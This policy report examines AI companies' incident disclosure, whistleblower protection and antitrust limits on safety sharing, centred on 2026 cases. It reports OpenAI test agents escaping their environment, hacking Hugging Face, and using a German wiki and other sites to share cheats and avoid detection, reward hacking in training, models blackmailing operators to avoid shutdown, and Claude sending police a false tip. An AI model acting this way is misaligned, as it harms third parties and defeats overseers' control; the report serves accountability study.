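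OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times (2026), which ran the same story. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that five people later told Reuters some staff had raised concerns about the company's security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Journalists look for warnings after something has gone wrong, and a large company probably also receives many warnings about problems that never occur. But these two employees had named the specific weakness, and the executives cited the release schedule as their reason for not waiting.

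Members of Congress had already been asking OpenAI about the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that on August 31 OpenAI answered a letter from Representative Greg Casar without mentioning the warnings. Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained about the omission in October, after the Times made the warnings public.

### Would better protection have brought them out?

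The two employees spoke up inside the company, so better legal protection would have helped mainly by letting them take their concerns outside it. SB 53 was already in force and covers both autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from control, but the employees would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They would have had an easier case if OpenAI promised closer monitoring in its published safety plan than it carried out, because they could then have reported a violation without estimating the harm.

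The federal bill would have fitted their situation better, because they had warned of a danger and the emails recorded how the company responded. Under that bill they could also have written to Casar, whereas LawAI doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

Even a protected report might not have stopped the tests. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. Still, if employees had been protected, the warnings might have become known months earlier, in time for lawmakers to ask OpenAI about them before the attacks.

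Employees also have to believe the protection will work. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates, says Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating the summer's attacks. It also reports that Balesni said he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

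Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without seeing what the three researchers shared. Whoever is right, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would specifically protect an employee who took a concern to an outside safety group. The researchers said the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). That seems likely even if OpenAI had good reason to fire them, because colleagues cannot see the evidence either.

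### Confidential reports to a regulator

AI companies have good reasons to keep training methods and unrepaired security flaws secret, and the same reasons support punishing employees who leak them. Leaked chat logs would expose users' private information. Spying is also a real threat. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room.

Few of these reasons apply to a confidential report to a regulator. The two OpenAI employees could have said which tests lacked monitoring, when they had warned executives and what answer they received. An investigator could have followed that up without the model's weights, design or training data, and could have asked for further details under confidentiality rules.

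The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend that immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers, so that employees could report dangerous but legal practices without risking a trade-secret lawsuit.

The regulator also has to keep the report confidential. California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, which protects the company's secrets as well as the employee. But LawAI notes that the law does not require the attorney general to keep the employee's identity secret. The EU's AI Office offers more protection through an encrypted channel, opened in November 2025, where people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

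Because regulators may still ignore a warning, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities have not taken appropriate action, normally within three months. This resembles the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, but adds a deadline that makes it easier to tell when the other channels have failed. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an employee must have reason to believe that the company has broken the law.

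## Sharing between rivals and the limits of antitrust law

AI companies can learn about dangers from their competitors as well as from their own employees. In 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would work toward sharing such information, and nine more later made the same promise.

### What became of the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns the companies' eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. It scores all 16 companies much as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, using only what they had published by the end of 2024. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of the answers. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

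Four of the questions concern information sharing. All 16 companies got the point for joining a sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Nine (56 percent) showed that they shared information with other companies. Seven (44 percent) belonged to a forum that passes on information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5 percent) showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. Excluding the question about joining a forum, the companies earned 18 of 48 possible points, or 38 percent.

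A company's score may understate how much it shares, since none had promised to publish evidence of sharing, or overstate it, since a company could earn a point largely by belonging to the right forum. The White House had not set up a way to check. The researchers suggest that companies making such commitments should report publicly on what they did, for example after six months.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

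OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary sharing agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as groups trying to break into or manipulate a model, and their methods
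- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information shared through it, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, tests and incident plans. A company that hears about a jailbreak can therefore fix its own model, but may not use what it learns to build a stronger one. That limit is hard to enforce for information about capabilities, because a company that learns how good a rival's model has become at hacking can't forget it when planning its own research.

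Outsiders can verify little about what AI companies share with each other. The Frontier Model Forum said in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no totals and no example of a flaw that a company had fixed as a result, so readers cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or one supplies most of the information. The forum could publish the number of warnings and how many led to a fix without helping attackers.

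The agreement also leaves out many developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that no startups belong to the forum, and neither does SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's AI company is now called. The forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

### Sharing about copied models

The clearest use of the forum in 2026 concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own large models into cheaper ones. A competitor can also distill a company's model without permission, and the copy may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the forum to share information on attempts at unauthorized distillation.

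Sharing helps because a copier can spread its questions over many accounts at several companies, so each company sees only part of the pattern. Just Security cites a think tank's list of what the companies could usefully compare, including account details, network origins and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical prompts produce identical codes, so two companies can tell that they received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote. A copier could evade a simple version of this check by changing a word.

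The companies appear to have stopped at detection. Chris Meserole, the forum's director, testified to Congress that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He also said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in hacking ability, with open models going from 6–10 months behind closed ones in 2025 to 4–7 months behind in mid-2026. Neither figure measures how much of the change distillation caused.

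Members also have a strong commercial reason to cooperate here. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, US authorities estimate that unauthorized model copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year. The members' cooperation against a common competitor is weak evidence that they would be as open about a failure that embarrasses only one of them.

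### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

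OpenAI tested how the Claude models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual questions and opportunities to deceive. The Claude models did well when a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions without web access, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more things up.

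Anthropic looked for flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation and sabotage, mostly in simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as making drugs or biological weapons. Overall, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operator to avoid a shutdown.

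The exercise gave readers results for two companies' models on the same tests, which system cards seldom provide. It also exposed each company's models to tests that their developer had not designed.

Such exercises are rare partly because access to a company's model is commercially useful to its rivals. Weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Each company must also accept that a competitor will publish its failures, which is easier when both expect to do about equally well. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have tested only released models because they feared regulators. Commercial secrecy would explain that choice just as well, since letting a rival test an unreleased model would show it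 how strong the next product was.

### Safety research that stays inside

Companies also keep some of their safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post whose author calls parts of it speculative, collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company does publish most of its research on existential risks. Both may be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as abuse and prompt injection. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risks. Two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish, but said teams weigh the benefit against the effort.

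Most unpublished work probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes time, and many engineering improvements are too small to justify one. Some findings would help attackers if published. Researchers also worry that published descriptions of AI misbehavior could end up in training data and teach later models to misbehave.

The commercial reasons are harder to defend. A method that makes a model safer can also be a selling point. If regulation tightens, a company that already has the necessary methods will have an advantage over its rivals. A company might also hide an effective safeguard because it is too expensive to use and critics would ask why it wasn't in use. The post offers no documented case of this at an AI company. It does cite an interview study of the self-driving car industry, in which employees described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and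 one called the data "the new gold".

Nobody has measured the losses from this duplication. If five companies each put ten researchers on the same problem for six months, they use 25 years of researchers' time, compared with 5 if one company did the work and shared it. Some of the repetition is useful, because independent teams can catch each other's mistakes. The greater harm probably comes when a company releases a more dangerous model because it never found a fix that another company already had. Outside researchers also lose time, because they have to guess which problems the companies have already solved.

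### What antitrust law forbids

AI companies often cite antitrust law as a reason for not cooperating more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal "per se", whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harms to competition against the benefits.

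The details of an agreement matter a great deal, but a rough ranking is possible:

| What AI companies might do together | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share jailbreaks and attackers' methods | Low | Rivals learn little about each other's business plans |
| Test each other's released models | Low | Customers can already use the models |
| Share capabilities and release dates of unreleased models | Moderate | Each could adjust its own launch to its rivals' plans |
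| Agree to cut off the same suspected copiers | Moderate to high | It resembles a boycott |
| Agree to delay a release or pause development | High | It restricts output |
| Share prices or costs | High | It makes price-fixing easier |

Safety is a weaker defense against an antitrust claim than it may seem. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to a pause would have to make a very similar argument.

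Antitrust law is much less strict about what a company does alone. Felstead cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement a court could examine.

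### Legal risk or excuse?

Companies have some reason to be cautious. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Private plaintiffs can also sue under antitrust law, and normally collect three times their losses if they win. One such suit was filed in September 2026, about a week after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint in AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paid subscribers. The plaintiffs will need to show more than similar public statements, but even a weak case is expensive to defend.

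Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saw no need for an antitrust waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate on safety. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).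 The companies had requested a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes far beyond sharing jailbreaks.

Companies that agree to joint delays or boycotts therefore face a real legal risk. That risk poorly explains why companies keep quiet about model flaws, since the forum's members already share information about them without an exemption. It explains almost nothing about unpublished safety research, because a company can publish its own findings without making an agreement with anyone.

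### Guidance or a safe harbor

The easiest remedy is official guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", and they could say the same about AI risks. They were already rewriting their general guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow for sharing details of a new jailbreak but may be fast enough for setting up a standing agreement.

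Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Guidance has a weakness too, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state authorities.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions that are temporary, open to review and demonstrably linked to a risk.

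Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks went further in July 2026 with the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Their bill would create a safe harbor that shields companies from liability for sharing information on six kinds of AI risk, including theft or distillation by a hostile state, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first told the Justice Department about the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need the department's approval, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

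Even with the protection, a company could be sued and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. A pause that also saved the companies money would invite a dispute about their motives. The bill's protection for sharing information does not cover boycotts, so companies wanting to cut off the same suspected copier would probably have to notify the department first. An article in Just Security considers abuse of these protections highly unlikely, but it was written by people who helped develop the proposal.

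The bill would also exempt the notices to the Justice Department from public-records requests, so several companies could agree to hold back a dangerous model without the public learning of the agreement or the danger. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish a summary once the risk had passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, quoted by Senator Schiff's office (2026), expects the bill to make companies more open, because they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The bill is more likely to increase sharing between companies than disclosure to the public, which it does not require.

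In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill. Claims Journal gave any AI proposal a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

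The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first collected reports of near misses itself, but aviation workers were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, took over the job. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names, issue alerts and publish many of the reports in a database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

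Companies share information about cyberattacks through industry-wide centers. Banks set up one of the first in 1999. A bank that detects an attack can send the center technical details, such as the attacker's network address, and the center can warn other banks without naming the victim. A color code shows recipients how widely they may share the information. In 2015 Congress exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law.

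| Condition | Aviation | Cybersecurity centers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient | NASA | Usually a nonprofit that members fund | The Frontier Model Forum, which represents its members |
| Legal protection | For most unintentional violations | For sharing threat information | No law specific to AI risks |
| Participants | Individual workers | Many companies, large and small | Six companies |
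| Anonymity | Easy among thousands of flights | Often possible | Difficult among six companies |
| Public results | Database of reports | Some alerts | General descriptions |

AI companies are closer to the cybersecurity model because they have a place to send warnings and an incentive to cooperate against common attackers. Legal protection alone would not make them share them, however. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93 percent in two years, despite the 2015 law.

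Near misses are a bigger gap. In its 2026 brief, the forum recommends that companies voluntarily share information about events too minor to require a report, and warns that they will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. The FAA's early experience supports that warning, though the forum's members would also benefit from narrower reporting laws. Airlines must report accidents, and their staff can also report near misses in confidence.

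Aviation workers don't need their employer's permission to report safety problems. A similar system for AI would have given the two OpenAI employees who worried about unmonitored tests somewhere to send their warning. Removing names would protect them less than it protects pilots, because a description of an unusual model or test could identify the company and perhaps the team. To prevent this, analysts might have to combine several cases or delay publication.

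A new industry body could take on this work. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan to launch one by early 2027, with standards for testing, incident reporting and outside auditors. It would be modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, but the AI companies plan to go ahead without government oversight. Their body could collect near-miss reports from developers outside the forum, but any rule it made to slow releases could still face an antitrust challenge.

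## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff had noticed, so outsiders can compare what the company knew at each point with what it told people.

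### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server, and later used it to reach the internet | A team inside OpenAI saw some of this around May 26 |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
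| July 4–6 | The agents overloaded the server, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it | Incident responders, and JFrog, the maker of the server's software |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face published a notice | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigated a new alert and connected it to the attack | OpenAI, then Hugging Face on July 20 |
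| July 21 | OpenAI said its models were responsible | The public |
| August 5 | Two OpenAI employees described the earlier signs at Black Hat, a security conference | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report | The public |

OpenAI said nothing for a week after the attack because it did not know its own agents were responsible. On July 17, after learning of Hugging Face's notice, it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates this contact to July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them, and its evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public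 on July 21. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognized its own agents, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*.

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the July 19 alert, but the alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI connected it to the attack on Hugging Face only with that company's help. A reader of the statement alone could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

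It is harder to say whether OpenAI did not know or did not tell in the weeks before the attack, because some employees had information that had not reached the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered. But on-call staff had identified the message board on June 27, and another team had seen agents using it a month before that. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

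OpenAI's responders had known since July 5, the day after the outage, that agents had taken control of the server. The company mentioned neither the outage nor the takeover on July 21 or in its updates the following week, and the public learned of both at the August 5 talk. OpenAI had called its July 21 findings preliminary, and it may have wanted to understand how the events were related before describing them. It also had good reason to keep the software flaw quiet until JFrog could repair it, but it could have disclosed the earlier takeover without describing the flaw.

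### What each account added

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown autonomous AI agent had carried out an attack from start to finish, according to Smalley, a reporter for The Record. Five days later, OpenAI said that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the attack while looking for the answers to a test.

Other AI executives soon demanded more information about the attack. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

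On July 28 OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement, at about the time Hugging Face published a long technical account. Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two in its headline. In the bullet points, OpenAI named the software its agents had exploited and disclosed that the agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. According to TechSpot, OpenAI disclosed the accounts after Reuters had reported on one of them, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

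In one bullet point, OpenAI wrote that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, which was true but narrow. It added in August that a model related to Astra, its next model, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own server on July 19. The two models had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behavior, so the incident is only weak evidence of how Astra would behave. Customers might still have wanted to know about it before Astra came out in early September.

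At the August 5 talk, OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace and engineer Michael Dalton traced the breach back to May 7, Fortune reported. They also showed some of what the agents had written. One agent wrote "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" when it found that it had administrator rights, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

The 37-page report of August 26, released the same day as a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, added the June 27 alert and the scale of the damage to the public account. OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A table at the end of the report dates the first file an agent left on the internal server to April 20, more than two weeks before the events OpenAI described at Black Hat began.

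OpenAI also described how its training had contributed. Some tasks were impossible as set, and agents sometimes earned rewards for getting around the obstacle in ways OpenAI had not intended. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside the task. Other developers can use this finding because they train models in similar ways. The finding is unflattering to OpenAI, and nobody outside the company had the records needed to discover it.

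### What OpenAI's report left out

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt its researchers had given the agents, any computer code, or the examples of the agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's account was slightly shorter but included code and evidence from its systems.

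Security is a plausible reason for leaving out code, since parts of a working attack could help other attackers. It doesn't explain the missing messages, because OpenAI had already shown them to an audience of hackers. The prompt matters because it could show whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay within their test environment. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt.

OpenAI also did not explain why on-call staff advised letting the test continue on June 27. Stopping it then was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, which began less than two weeks later. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such signals. It did not mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier. The public learned of those warnings from The New York Times on September 29.

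### The German wiki

On September 4, Reuters reported a separate incident in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter. According to the article, OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. Starting in May, they made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

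Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, emphasized that ordinary web searching, rather than any monitoring system, had exposed the activity.

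By then, OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and had kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The researchers also reported that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). If those visitors shut the agents down, someone at OpenAI probably knew by July, since the activity lasted about two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story, and did not say when it had found out.

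It is less clear whether anyone suppressed the information. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. Nolan, summarizing the Reuters story, wrote that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, but the September 4 story supports only the claim that colleagues resisted a wider investigation.

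Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the wiki incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This is partly true, since OpenAI's August report had already described agents leaving notes for one another during ordinary training tasks. But those notes were on OpenAI's own server, whereas the wiki belonged to someone else, who spent hours cleaning it up. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the case suggested such behavior might not be confined to hacking tests. Similarity to earlier cases is also a poor reason to leave an incident out, because readers need to know how often agents misbehave.

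OpenAI told some officials more than others. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack, he and Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

### More sites, and more on Hugging Face

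Within days, six sets of investigators had found traces of the same agents on more than ten other sites. Von Arx's group counted 23 sites and the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, but Reuters could not verify every claim. The sites included a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher and link shorteners run by two universities. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the wiki's host, Helmut Leitner, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

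On July 28 OpenAI had promised to keep notifying the owners of services where its models had used exposed login details. The promise did not strictly cover Leitner, because agents could edit the open wiki without login details. OpenAI also wrote on July 28 that it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack, and it repeated this in September. That may well be true, but it does not indicate how many lesser incidents the company has found. The page's dated updates, from July 28, July 29 and August 26, do not mention the wiki.

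On September 17 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026)). OpenAI had already disclosed some of this in its August report, which said that on May 13 an agent used an exposed Hugging Face login token to look for a file, and that on May 26 agents used six more tokens to create repositories and relay web traffic. OpenAI said it had no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July attack. It did not describe either episode as a search for weaknesses, so Reuters mainly added that the agents had probed the site itself.

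By then, OpenAI had started to report such cases more regularly. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it had promised after Reuters exposed the wiki incident. The framework sets out how OpenAI will track and disclose cases in which a model's behavior departs from what people intended. OpenAI also described six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing an internal process for raising such problems.

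### Anthropic and Meta

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a similar case at Anthropic a few months earlier. In October, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had got into other organizations' systems during tests.

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension suggests that Anthropic took the pattern more seriously than the word "minimal" implies.

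In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic needed better monitoring if it took most of the two months to notice the tip, or a rule about whom to tell and how soon if it noticed early and waited. Either way, the police had reason to want a quick warning, since a convincing false tip could send detectives after an innocent person.

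The evidence about Meta is weaker. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary from August, lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models escaped controlled environments and attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". It merges the three companies' incidents into one event, although OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to two of its own models. The summary is therefore an unreliable source on what Meta's models did, and it can't be used to determine whether Meta disclosed its incident sooner or later than the others.

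### Openness or exposure?

These disclosures can be read as unusual openness, since few companies publish an hour-by-hour account of their own security failures, or as admissions that companies made once others could expose them. The best evidence is whether the companies disclosed information that outsiders had little chance of finding on their own.

| Information | Who published it first | Could outsiders have found it? |
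|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI, July 21 | Very likely, since Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server |
| Agents used accounts on other services | Reuters for one account, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Staff saw warning signs before July 8 | OpenAI, August 5 and 26 | Only through insiders |
| Training encouraged the behavior | OpenAI, August 26 | No |
| Agents took over a German wiki | Reuters and outside researchers, September 4 | Yes |
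| Claude sent police a false tip | Anthropic, October 9 | Probably not |

OpenAI's prompt statement on July 21 is weak evidence of openness, because Hugging Face already knew who was responsible and OpenAI could not have kept the secret for long. Its account of the training is better evidence, because OpenAI could have described the attack without it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* also credits OpenAI for disclosing alignment problems in another internal model on July 20, the day before its statement about Hugging Face.

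The wiki is the strongest evidence against OpenAI. The company knew about it and had recently promised to share what it learned from a related failure, but still didn't disclose it until a news agency published the story. OpenAI was fairly open about the causes of an incident the public already knew about, but much less open about the existence of other incidents. Dye's model of disclosure predicts this pattern, because a company loses little by staying silent as long as outsiders don't know it has something to disclose.

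Anthropic's report on the false tip fits the first reading better, since the police had little chance of tracing a spam message to an AI company, but the timing leaves some doubt. Researchers had spent September searching the web for traces of AI agents, and Anthropic was 17 days from publishing a prospectus and could have been sued for leaving out a material risk. Either the searches or the prospectus could have prompted Anthropic to disclose what it would otherwise have disclosed later or not at all.

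Companies that search harder for incidents will have more of them to report. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its agents' work. A developer that had checked only a few thousand could have truthfully reported far fewer problems. A count of incidents is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also says how much of its agents' activity it examined. If a company published both figures, along with the date it discovered each incident, outsiders could tell whether it was slow to detect incidents or slow to disclose them, without learning anything that would help an attacker.

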